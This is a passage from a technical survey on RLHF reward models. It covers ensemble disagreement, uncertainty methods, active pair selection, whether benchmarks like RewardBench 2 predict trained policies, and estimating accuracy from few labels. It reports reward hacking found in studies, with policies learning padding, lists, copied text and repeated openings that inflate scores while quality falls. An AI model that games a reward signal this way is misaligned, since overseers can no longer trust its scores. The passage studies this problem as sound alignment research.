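The researchers also used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries, then scored the winner with the others. The winner scored 2.21 points above an average summary on the model used to pick it, 1.96 points above on models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points above on models from other runs. The researchers conclude that models from the same pretraining run also overestimate the winner's true quality, so a group of them isn't varied enough. The gap between models from different runs widens as the number of samples grows.

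However, the gap widens in proportion to the gain. Scores from other runs' models showed 76% of the gain both with 64 summaries and with just two. We would expect this if the scores of any two such models had a constant correlation of about 0.76. For normally distributed scores, that correlation also implies that the models rank 22% to 23% of random pairs differently, close to the 21.9% in the table. So the best-of-N results show how the same moderate disagreement produces a larger gap as selection gets stronger, not that the models agree less about the best summaries than about ordinary ones.

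Disagreement between reward models increased during reinforcement learning on the summarization task. At regular intervals, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell as training went on. It fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for reward models from different pretraining runs.

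The researchers conclude that the preference data don't determine how reward models should score unfamiliar responses, so each model scores them differently. This is plausible, but a trained policy's five summaries are probably also more alike than the original policy's. That would lower the correlation even if the reward models were unchanged, because they would rank similar summaries less consistently. Pretraining seeds mattered more than fine-tuning seeds even though both groups of reward models ranked the same summaries, so that difference must come from what the models learned.

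### How reward models can agree and all be wrong

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several of them should cancel some of the mistakes out. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with groups of five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. A larger gold reward model supplied the labels, and in some runs the researchers deliberately flipped 25% of them. They compared averaging the five scores with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

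combined reward = average score − λ × score variance

With best-of-N, both cautious rules prevented overoptimization, even with 12,500 responses to choose from. Averaging also worked when the labels were clean, but with flipped labels the true reward eventually fell. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also required a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization.

*Helping or Herding?* used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Combining reward models did help, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the best of 64 summaries above an ordinary one:

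| Reward model used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Average of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five, different pretraining | 90.0% |

But the researchers also found unwanted behaviors that no group of five reward models prevented. After training on the assistant task, about half of the policy's replies were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data. On the summarization task, the summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original post. Policies trained on single reward models developed the same behaviors, so the members of the group had all learned to reward them.

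The earlier example can show why disagreement does not reveal such cases. Suppose a padded answer is worse than a short one by 1 point, but every reward model overrates padding by 3 points. Each model then scores the padded answer 2 points higher, plus or minus its own random error. The models are wrong on 98% of such pairs but disagree on 4% of them, the same rate as on easy pairs that they nearly always get right.

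An extreme case comes from the summarization project, where the researchers also tested a crude method of judging summaries, preferring the one to which a supervised model assigned higher probability. On the trained policy's summaries, the 1.3B and 6.7B supervised models agreed with each other on 90.2% of pairs, far more than the two reward models did. They agreed with labellers on only 48.0% and 47.3% respectively, slightly below chance. The two models agreed so often because they shared an irrelevant bias toward shorter summaries. Both chose the shorter one about 70% of the time, because each extra word lowers a text's total probability.

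*Helping or Herding?* cites earlier work suggesting that groups of models estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate it far from the training data. If slightly longer summaries tend to win in the training pairs, every model may learn that longer is better, with no examples in the data to show where this stops being true. A policy can then produce summaries much longer than any in the dataset that all the models score highly.

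Reward models sometimes make different errors on unfamiliar examples. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on a toy task in which an agent should stay in one of two rooms. The agent that collected the training data rarely visited the other room, so single reward models sometimes gave places there very high scores by accident. New agents trained on a single reward model often went after these scores and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models fixed the problem because their accidental high scores were in different places. Averaging therefore helps when the models' errors are random where data is scarce, rather than in the same direction.

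This may also help explain the difference between the two studies of language models. Human labels may consistently favour lists or longer answers, and every model trained on them can learn that preference. Labels flipped at random don't favour any style. But Coste and colleagues trained all five models on the same flipped labels, so the models probably shared some of the errors too.

### Newer estimates of uncertainty

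Training many full reward models takes a lot of compute, so recent studies often share most of the network between models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* starts from one partly trained reward model based on Gemma-2B, a small open model, and freezes everything except its final layer. The researchers then trained ten versions of that layer, each with only 2,048 weights, on the same preference data and tested these "heads" on four parts of RewardBench: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

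For the preferred responses, the average variance of the ten scores was above 4 in every part, or a standard deviation of at least 2 points. The margins also varied substantially, but their variance alone doesn't show how often the heads would choose different winners. A standard deviation of 2 points would often change the winner if the average margin were 1, but rarely if it were 10. All ten heads use the same frozen features, so they can't disagree about anything those features leave out. Ten separately pretrained models might well have disagreed more.

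The researchers trained GPT-2, an early and very small language model, with the KL penalty for each response multiplied by the variance of its score, so that the policy would move less towards responses with uncertain rewards. They trained 80 policies this way and 80 with the ordinary penalty. Of the policies trained with the ordinary penalty, 29% ended up worse than the original model, compared with 5% of those trained with the variance-weighted penalty. The average reward was about the same for both groups.

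The difference may have come from a stronger penalty overall rather than from knowing which scores were uncertain. If the variances on GPT-2's responses were as large as those on RewardBench, multiplying the penalty by them made it several times stronger overall. A uniformly stronger penalty would also keep policies closer to the original model and make their results vary less. A fair comparison would give both groups the same average penalty.

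*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty: training several small networks on shared features, training several sets of lightweight changes to the whole model, randomly switching off parts of one model, and calculating the uncertainty of the final layer's weights. None was consistently best. The base model's size and earlier training had the largest effects, and methods that kept the base model frozen worked much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. This may be because a frozen model's features limit what the layers on top can disagree about.

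The comparison counts a prediction as confident if the ranges of plausible scores for the two responses don't overlap. This can understate confidence in the ranking. If five models give the first response scores from 1 to 5, and each gives the second response exactly one point less, the ranges largely overlap even though every model scores the first response higher. Centring the scores reduces this problem, but calculating a range for the difference between the two scores would avoid it. The researchers tested only on RewardBench and left out reinforcement learning, so their results don't show which method would best detect errors on a policy's own responses.

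Two papers from June 2026 propose ways to represent uncertainty without using groups of models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should predict a distribution of rewards for each response, and derives the single number used in training from that distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict several quantiles of the reward and treats the distance between high and low quantiles as its uncertainty. It uses conformal prediction to guarantee that the resulting ranges contain the right value a chosen share of the time, though such guarantees normally apply only to new data that resemble the data used to set the ranges. The lists and long summaries above show that a reward model can be confidently wrong about responses from a changing policy, while the paper starts from the idea that the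 model is very uncertain about them.

### Choosing pairs because reward models disagree

Developers can also use disagreement to choose which pairs to send to labellers, which is a form of active learning. When several reward models disagree on a pair, a label shows which of them were wrong, whereas a label on a pair they agree on will often just confirm their prediction.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for choosing response pairs on the UltraFeedback prompts. Each prompt had responses from a pool of 30 open models, and a group of small networks on a shared frozen model predicted each response's reward and uncertainty. A rule then chose two responses, and a large language model judged which was better. The researchers then used the collected data to train an ordinary reward model, tested on RewardBench 2, and a policy with DPO, tested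 on four general benchmarks. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the gains in points.

| How the pair was chosen | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +27.8 | +4.6 |
| Most uncertain preference | +29.7 | +1.6 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | +33.9 | +12.0 |
| Best and worst according to the judge | +31.8 | +11.1 |
| Always Qwen 32B over Qwen 0.6B | +10.0 | +13.7 |

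Choosing the most uncertain pairs improved the reward model by 1.9 points over random selection, just under the 2 points that the researchers consider significant. It made the policy worse by 3 points, well above their significance threshold of 0.8. Choosing pairs with a large quality gap worked much better for both.

The formula for the uncertainty rule helps explain this. Let Δ be the predicted margin and u the combined uncertainty of the two scores. The rule picks the pair with the largest value of

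σ(Δ + u) − σ(Δ − u)

If u = 1, this is 0.46 for a predicted margin of 0 and only 0.10 for a margin of 3. The rule therefore favours pairs with close predicted scores, even when the scores in other pairs are just as uncertain. Labels on close pairs tend to be noisy, and Melikidze and colleagues argue that pairs with large gaps give a clearer training signal.

The pairs in the table's bottom row, where the source alone decided the label, produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. The researchers attribute the reward model's poor score to a lack of variety, since the same two models wrote every pair. A reward model that had mostly learned to recognize the larger Qwen model's writing would also do badly on RewardBench 2, and their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

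Random selection is also a strong baseline in online DPO, where the candidate responses come from the current policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found this by comparing it, on the same budget, with an active method that first looked for prompts on which the policy was uncertain and then filtered pairs by their reward margins. One possible reason is that fresh responses from the policy are already relevant, which leaves less for a selection rule to improve.

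Disputed pairs may be more useful if the extra effort goes into labelling them well. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), the reward model handles most comparisons during reinforcement learning, and a stronger, more expensive judge handles the most uncertain ones. Disagreement therefore determines which comparisons get a better label, and the policy update uses the judge's verdicts directly.

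Pairs chosen for disagreement give a distorted picture of the reward models, even if they are useful for training. Suppose half of a policy's pairs have a gap of 2 and half have a gap of 0.5. A developer keeps only the pairs on which the two equally noisy models from earlier disagree, then tests those two models and two new models of the same quality on the pairs that remain.

| | All pairs | Only disputed pairs |
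|---|---|---|
| Original two models disagree | 24% | 100% |
| Two new models disagree | 24% | 39% |
| Average accuracy of the original models | 83% | 50% |
| Average accuracy of the new models | 83% | 72% |

About 91% of the disputed pairs have the smaller gap, so even the new models disagree more and make more mistakes on them. The original models look much worse than the new ones purely because of how the pairs were selected. Exactly one of the two original models is right on each disputed pair, so their average accuracy is 50% no matter how good they are.

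The same distortion arises when someone trains a new reward model on such pairs and tests it on the leftover ones. To measure how much reward models disagree about a policy's ordinary responses, a developer needs a random sample of those responses, set aside before selection starts. This sample can be large because measuring disagreement requires no labels.

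## Does accuracy on a set of pairs predict the policy that training produces?

Testing a reward model on labelled pairs takes little compute. Training a policy with it and then testing the policy is a better check, but few developers have enough compute to do that for every candidate. Developers therefore use accuracy on the pairs instead, which works only if the reward models that do best on the pairs also produce the best policies.

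Whether accuracy on a set of pairs predicts the resulting policy depends partly on how the developer uses the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model only has to rank samples from one policy, so the gaps between scores don't matter. Razin and colleagues point out that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. Reinforcement learning on language models mostly uses policy gradient methods, which raise or lower a response's probability according to how its score compares with the average. The gaps between scores therefore matter, and the policy that produces the samples changes during training.

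Even for best-of-N, near-perfect accuracy on pairs may not ensure good selections. Suppose a reward model ranks a policy's responses perfectly, except that it scores one kind of terrible response highest, and that kind makes up 1% of the output. The reward model is still right on 98% of random pairs. But 15% of batches of 16 responses contain at least one terrible response, as do 47% of batches of 64, and best-of-N selects a terrible response from every such batch.

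### Predicting best-of-N results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Most prompts have one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the right one highest, so random guessing gets 25%. The responses come from 20 language models and some human writers.

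| Part | Prompts | Right response | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate, according to two AI judges | Inaccurate, in some cases because the model had instructions to slip in subtle errors |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Break the rule |
| Maths | 183 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses | Comply |
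| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow | Incorrect |

The benchmark's wrong responses include both natural model mistakes and deliberate errors, so it mixes ordinary sampled comparisons with ones closer to edited pairs. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores on its six parts, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt.

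RewardBench 2 tested whether its scores predict how well reward models choose among responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks, which cover maths, coding, general knowledge, reasoning, chat and following instructions. The supervised version of Tülu 3 8B generated 16 responses to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models picked the response it scored highest. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it picked. The factuality section was the best single predictor. The Focus and Ties sections were weaker predictors, perhaps because none of the seven benchmarks tests those skills directly.

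The 113 reward models covered a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. If the relationship is linear and the scatter around it is the same at every score, the correlation would fall to about 0.66 among reward models whose scores vary half as much, and to about 0.40 among those that vary a quarter as much. The top few entries on a leaderboard vary by a quarter as much or less, so the correlation would be about 0.40 or lower for a developer choosing between them.

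### The same benchmark in reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm. The model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO. A version that Tülu's developers had trained with DPO scored 60.3.

Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 tended to produce worse policies. Above that low range, scores no longer predicted policy quality. Well-matched reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

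PPO produced much worse policies when the reward model and the policy started from different models. The best reward model that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72.8% on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.7% for the best 8B reward model that started from a Tülu model. Yet the top-scoring Llama-Instruct reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. Both starting models come from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, so shared pretraining was not enough to prevent the problem. Policies were also worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, though the effect was smaller.

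It isn't clear why the starting point matters so much. A reward model built from the policy's own supervised version may represent that policy's responses better. Or the mismatched reward models' scores may have been bunched so tightly that the KL penalty outweighed them. The researchers reduced the penalty's coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 and still saw the drop, but offsetting tightly bunched scores might take a much larger reduction.

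Four other tests, including RM-Bench, also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly. Across the 17 reward models, scores on these tests had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with RewardBench 2 scores. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from their own policy, instead of downloading the model itself.

### Predicting people's votes

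*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares how well two kinds of test pairs predict what people think of the trained policy. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts.

The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 6,120 people compared answers from 20 leading models. The second uses 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks with checkable answers. For each prompt, one of four models wrote 32 answers, and the researchers dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. The right and wrong answers to a prompt come from the same model, so a reward model can't tell them apart by recognizing which model wrote them. Length didn't help either, since a baseline that prefers longer answers was right on only 46% of these pairs.

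The 32 samples also show that on the coding problems, many reward models eventually picked worse answers as N grew and they had more to choose from. The same thing happens in the example of the rare terrible response.

To find out which measures predict the quality of the trained policy, Frick and colleagues used DPO to train nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. The base model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model ranked the responses, and its top choice was paired with a response drawn at random from the rest of the ranking. The researchers then collected 12,190 votes on the trained policies through Chatbot Arena.

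Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77 between the reward models' ranking and the policies' ranking. Accuracy on the checkable answers was a weaker predictor but still informative, especially in maths. Among these nine reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

One of the measures that failed was how closely each reward model's ranking of the 20 Chatbot Arena models matched people's ranking. This agreement had almost no correlation with how good the trained policy was. A reward model can rank models correctly by recognizing their styles, but that is little use for choosing between 16 responses from the same model.

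Cross-model pairs predicted the results better than pairs from single models, even though the reward models were used to rank samples from one policy. The human votes came from the same website as the final test, and most of the training prompts came from the same pool as the test prompts. Matching the prompts and judges can apparently make up for using responses from different models.

The evidence is limited, though. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and this correlation was the best among more than 70 combinations of measure and category. The policies also had similar ratings. The highest-rated would beat the lowest-rated only about 56% of the time, and four of the nine were rated slightly lower than the untrained model. Frick and colleagues also caution that they tested only DPO, on a single base model.

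Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, ran a similar check for personal preferences. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, one following a particular user's preferences and the other avoiding them. Accuracy on these pairs had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older tests of personalization. They conclude that their benchmark is a faithful predictor, but they compared only six reward models. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and swapping two models in one of the rankings can move the correlation from 0.03 to 0.37.

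### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy records only which response scores higher. A policy gradient method also needs the scores to be far enough apart, and on responses that the policy actually writes. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which for a prompt x and a policy π is

reward variance = variance of r(x, y) when y comes from π

It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses from the policy. They proved that if this quantity is small, training is slow. The time it takes for the average reward to rise by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

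(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is. When the scores barely differ, the gradient is close to zero, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly.

Suppose a policy can give three responses to a prompt. Two reward models score them on the same scale from 0 to 1:

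| Response | How often the policy writes it | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 49% | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 |
| C | 49% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Model 2 ranks two correctly but wrongly puts A above B. However, nearly all of the range in Model 1's rewards separates A, which the policy hardly ever generates, from the other two, so its reward variance is 0.019, compared with 0.245 for Model 2.

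In the simplest form of policy gradient, where each response has its own adjustable parameter, the true reward initially rises about 58 times as fast when training on Model 2 as when training on Model 1, and twice as fast as when training on the true reward itself. Model 1 is better for best-of-N. With two samples, Model 2 wrongly picks A over B about 2% of the time, and Model 1 never makes a mistake.

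Rescaling the scores can remove some of this difference. GRPO, another common algorithm, divides the scores by their standard deviation within each prompt's batch. Most batches in the example would contain only B and C, and after the division Model 1's gap of 0.01 would be as wide as Model 2's gap of 1. But in practice, a gap that small might be mostly noise, which the division would also magnify.

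Razin and colleagues tested the theory on the five reward models described earlier, which differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy. They added the gold reward model and a flattened version of it, which kept the same ranking but moved the scores closer together.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
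| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% |
| Gold, flattened | 0.111 | 100% |

The flattened model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. One of the learned reward models also did better than the gold model for the first couple of passes through the data. The true reward then levelled off sooner with the learned model than with the gold model, and with long enough training on a learned model it can fall. With the unflattened gold model excluded, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's pairs. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

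The negative figure comes largely from the flattened model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. Variance ranks the five ordinary reward models in exactly the same order as accuracy on the policy's pairs, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two among those models. It can separate both from accuracy on UltraFeedback's pairs, which ranks the five in nearly the opposite order. Training on a policy's own responses seems to improve accuracy and variance together.

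High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy was inaccurate. It produced the largest gains in its own score, but not the largest gains in the true reward. The best reward model differed from one policy to another, which the theory also predicts, because how much a reward model's scores vary depends on which policy's responses it is scoring.

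### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Shang and colleagues show that for policy gradient methods, some make no difference and some help. Their argument starts from how training changes a response's logit, the number that determines its probability. If responses share no features, then

rate of change of y's logit = π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

Two kinds of scoring error therefore do little harm. If a response scores below the average, training makes it less likely, and it usually matters little whether the score is slightly too low or far too low. The exception is the best response, which the policy needs to find. If the policy hardly ever writes a response, π(y) is tiny, so a wrong score has almost no effect for a long time.

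Errors in the reward model can help when the policy would otherwise get stuck on a mediocre response. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and the policy writes it 1% of the time, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and the policy writes it 30% of the time, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. With correct rewards, the mediocre response's logit rises about 26 times as fast as the best one's because the policy writes it more often. The policy soon writes almost nothing else, which leaves it little to learn from. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response scores above the average, so training raises only that response's logit. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough.

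By the same reasoning, a bad response can do harm without getting the top score. If it is common and the reward model gives it a mediocre score, training can stall while the policy still produces it.

The proofs cover only a single prompt and a simple kind of policy. The benefit also depends on how the responses are related. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning to produce it may lead the policy to the best response instead of trapping it.

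Shang and colleagues used these ideas to adjust the accuracy measure. In their harm-aware version, a reward model passes a comparison if

highest score of any losing response < max(winner's score, policy's average score)

Suppose the policy's responses score 2 on average. If the winner scores 0.5 and a loser scores 1.5, ordinary accuracy counts a mistake but the harm-aware version doesn't, because training would push both responses down. If the loser scores 3, both measures count a mistake. The adjustment requires sampling from the policy, which takes little compute compared with training it. But if the test responses are all much worse than the policy's own, a reward model can pass every comparison without ranking any of them correctly.

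In one experiment, four language models were each trained with each of 13 reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, with ArmoRM as the gold reward model. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in gold reward than ordinary accuracy did. But no version of accuracy had a correlation as high as 0.4, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation below about 0.55 could be due to chance. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently raise the correlation.

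Shang and colleagues found these weak correlations when they measured accuracy on pairs from the same prompts they used for training. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results markedly worse. They had picked the 13 reward models to span a wide range of scores on RewardBench 2, so a narrow range can't explain the difference. The prompts probably matter, as they did in the PPO experiments. Labels may matter too, because ArmoRM both labelled the training-prompt pairs and scored the final policies. A reward model that tended to agree with ArmoRM therefore had an advantage in both measured accuracy and final policy score.

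This correlation is much lower than the 0.87 for best-of-16. Reinforcement learning also depends on score gaps, a KL penalty and a changing policy, none of which a fixed set of pairs can represent.

### Equal accuracy, opposite results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which accuracy did not predict a problem with the trained policy. It compares two judges, language models that explain their reasoning before choosing the better response. The benchmark figures below come from pairs, so those for RewardBench 2 are higher than they would be on its usual sets of four.

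| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE's human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right for the wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Right for the wrong reason, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Right for the wrong reason, PPE | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Two Qwen3-8B policies were then trained in the same way, one with Qwen3-14B as the judge and the other with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general ability.

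The researchers attribute the mismatch between accuracy and the trained policy to the judges' reasons for their verdicts. In one illustration, a judge correctly prefers a kind reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained by such a judge can learn to write bullet points without learning to be kind. For the lower half of the table, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and then checked whether the judge's explanation matched it, counting only the pairs the judge got right.

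Comparing two judges can't establish the cause, because they differ in many other ways. A judge's written explanation may also not be what drives its choice. In a more informative experiment, Lai and colleagues trained two 14B judges from the same starting model, rewarding one for correct verdicts and the other only when its explanation also matched. Both were 65.7% accurate on PPE, but the first gave wrong reasons for 45.7% of its correct verdicts and the second for 26.9%. Judges of the second kind consistently produced better policies. They were also slightly more accurate on the other two benchmarks, so better ranking may explain part of the improvement.

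*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) followed the whole course of training for creative writing. The gold judge, a 32B model trained on Reddit votes on pairs of stories, labelled additional human-written stories to train smaller judges. Some of these judges reason before answering, and others answer directly. Each policy then wrote pairs of stories, a small judge chose the winners, and DPO updated the policy on these new pairs.

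The reasoning judges were more accurate on human-written stories at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered directly produced policies with a higher peak rating from the gold judge. Further training raised the accuracy of one 4B reasoning judge from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the judge then produced a worse policy.

One run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size showed overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising after the responses have started to get worse.

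| Training step | Rating from the judge used in training | Rating from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 1808 | 803 |
| 460 | 1972 | 502 |

The two columns use separate scales, so ratings can be compared only within a column. The training judge's ratings imply that the later policy would win about 72% of comparisons with the earlier one, while the gold judge's ratings imply that it would lose about 85% of them. The policy peaked at step 320, and gold ratings could jump by more than 100 points within ten steps, but the fall is larger than that. The training judge's accuracy on human-written stories stayed the same throughout, since nobody retrained it.

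Raychev and colleagues caution that the gold judge may share preferences with the small judges that answer directly, because it also answers directly and comes from the same Qwen3 family. When a different Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policies, it preferred the direct-answer side 42 times, which is close to chance. In one of the winning policies, 94% of the stories had the same opening line, so the gold judge was apparently open to exploitation too. Each setting had only one training run, so the reversal between the two types of judges is less certain than the finding that a judge's score and an outside score can move in opposite directions.

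### Accuracy as a first filter

Malik and colleagues say that a good accuracy score on a benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. On this view, a developer can use a benchmark to discard the worst candidate reward models and test the rest more carefully.

Several results suggest that accuracy does predict the policy. In the PPO runs, the lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies. In the creative writing study, training the 4B reasoning judge raised its accuracy from about 60% to 83%, and the peak gold rating of its policy rose from 542 to 803. Differences that large seem to carry over to the policy. The evidence is stronger for best-of-N. The failures above mostly involve reward models that have similar scores or don't suit the policy.

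A filter can also reject good reward models, depending on which pairs it uses. Suppose a developer had required the five reward models that Razin and colleagues trained to reach 70% accuracy on UltraFeedback's pairs. The one trained entirely on the policy's own responses would have failed, despite having the highest reward variance and the highest accuracy on the policy's pairs. The one trained only on UltraFeedback would have passed with the top score. Razin and colleagues found that such reward models, accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's, train policies poorly and tend to cause reward hacking.

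Filtering reward models by accuracy is safest with a low threshold and with test pairs that resemble what the reward model will score during training. A score near chance on the developer's own prompts, with responses from the policy, is a good reason to reject a reward model. On a public benchmark, the same score might only mean that the reward model was trained on different responses. On either kind of test, a lead of two or three points among the top reward models is weak evidence that the leader will train a better policy, and how well a reward model matches the policy probably matters more.

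## How can accuracy on a policy's outputs be estimated from limited labels?

Razin and colleagues define accuracy relative to a given set of pairs, so an estimate has to start by specifying the target pairs. For example, a developer might want a reward model's accuracy on pairs of independent samples from checkpoint 400 of a policy, at temperature 1, on prompts picked at random from the training set. Using a different temperature or a later checkpoint would change the target.

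When problems have known answers, a developer can check everything the policy writes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for all 25,600 samples in each of its training runs. The reward came from a judge that was calibrated on four other models' answers and then frozen. The gap between the average reward and the policy's true share of correct answers stayed flat throughout training. This result applies to scores for single answers, not rankings of pairs.

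For open-ended requests, people have to read and compare the responses. With a limited number of labels, a developer has four main options:

| Method | Human labels it uses | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | New ones, on the policy's pairs | The labellers' preferences are the ones that matter |
| Group and reweight | Existing ones | Within a group, the reward model is equally accurate on old pairs and the policy's pairs |
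| Weight each pair | Existing ones | The old sources' probabilities are known, and the old pairs cover everything the policy writes |
| Machine labels plus human ones | A few new ones | The human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the target |

### Labelling a random sample

The simplest method is to sample pairs from the policy, have people label them, and count how often the reward model matches the label. For a 95% confidence interval,

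number of labels = (1.96 / half-width)² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

At 65% accuracy, an interval of ±3 points requires about 970 labels, and ±1.5 points requires about 3,900. These counts assume independent pairs, so each pair should have its own prompt. If a developer uses four pairs per prompt and the reward model's successes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, 970 labels give only as much precision as about 610 independent ones.

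The result is measured accuracy, which includes label noise. If single labels are right 75% of the time, the earlier correction turns a measured accuracy of 65% ± 3 points into 80% ± 6 points. The 6-point margin does not include uncertainty about the 75% figure.

### Reweighting groups of existing pairs

Developers often have labelled pairs from other sources. They can sort these into groups by source and difficulty, measure accuracy in each group, and average the results using the policy's mix of pairs:

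estimated accuracy = sum over groups of (group's share of the policy's pairs × accuracy in the group)

Here is a made-up example with 1,000 existing labels:

| Difference between responses | Existing pairs | Reward model's accuracy | Share of the policy's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 700 | 85% | 10% |
| Medium | 200 | 70% | 30% |
| Small | 100 | 58% | 60% |

The reward model is right on 79.3% of the existing pairs, but its estimated accuracy on the policy's pairs is 64.3%. The standard error rises from 1.3 to 3.1 points, because 60% of the estimate now depends on 100 pairs. The estimate from the existing labels is about as precise as one from 240 new labels on the policy's own pairs.

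To fill in the last column, the developer has to sort the policy's unlabelled pairs too. These pairs have no annotator marks such as "significantly better", but the developer could sort them by the score gap from a second reward model.

The method fails if the reward model is less accurate on the policy's pairs than on old pairs in the same group. For example, the policy's close pairs might contain padded lists that none of the old close pairs have. Labelling 100 of the policy's close pairs would provide only a rough check, since accuracy on them could differ from accuracy on the old close pairs by up to about 14 points by chance.

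### Weighting individual pairs

Ackermann and colleagues retrained reward models on old pairs, weighting each one by how much more likely the current policy was to produce it than the old policy. The same weights can be used to estimate accuracy:

estimated accuracy = total weight of correctly ranked pairs / total weight of all pairs

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A standard approximation is

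effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs have a weight of 10 and the other 950 have a weight of 0.5. The 50 heavy pairs make up just over half of the total weight. The weights sum to 975 and their squares to 5,237.5, so the effective sample size is about 180. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 3.4 points, compared with 1.4 with equal weights.

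Real weights can be far more uneven. In the earlier calculation, they reduced 278,496 pairs to the equivalent of about 34. Flattening the weights makes the estimate more stable, but the estimate then no longer describes the current policy.

As in training, computing the weights requires the old policy's probability for each response, calculated at the temperature used to sample it. The prompts also have to match the target distribution, because the weights only correct for differences in the responses.

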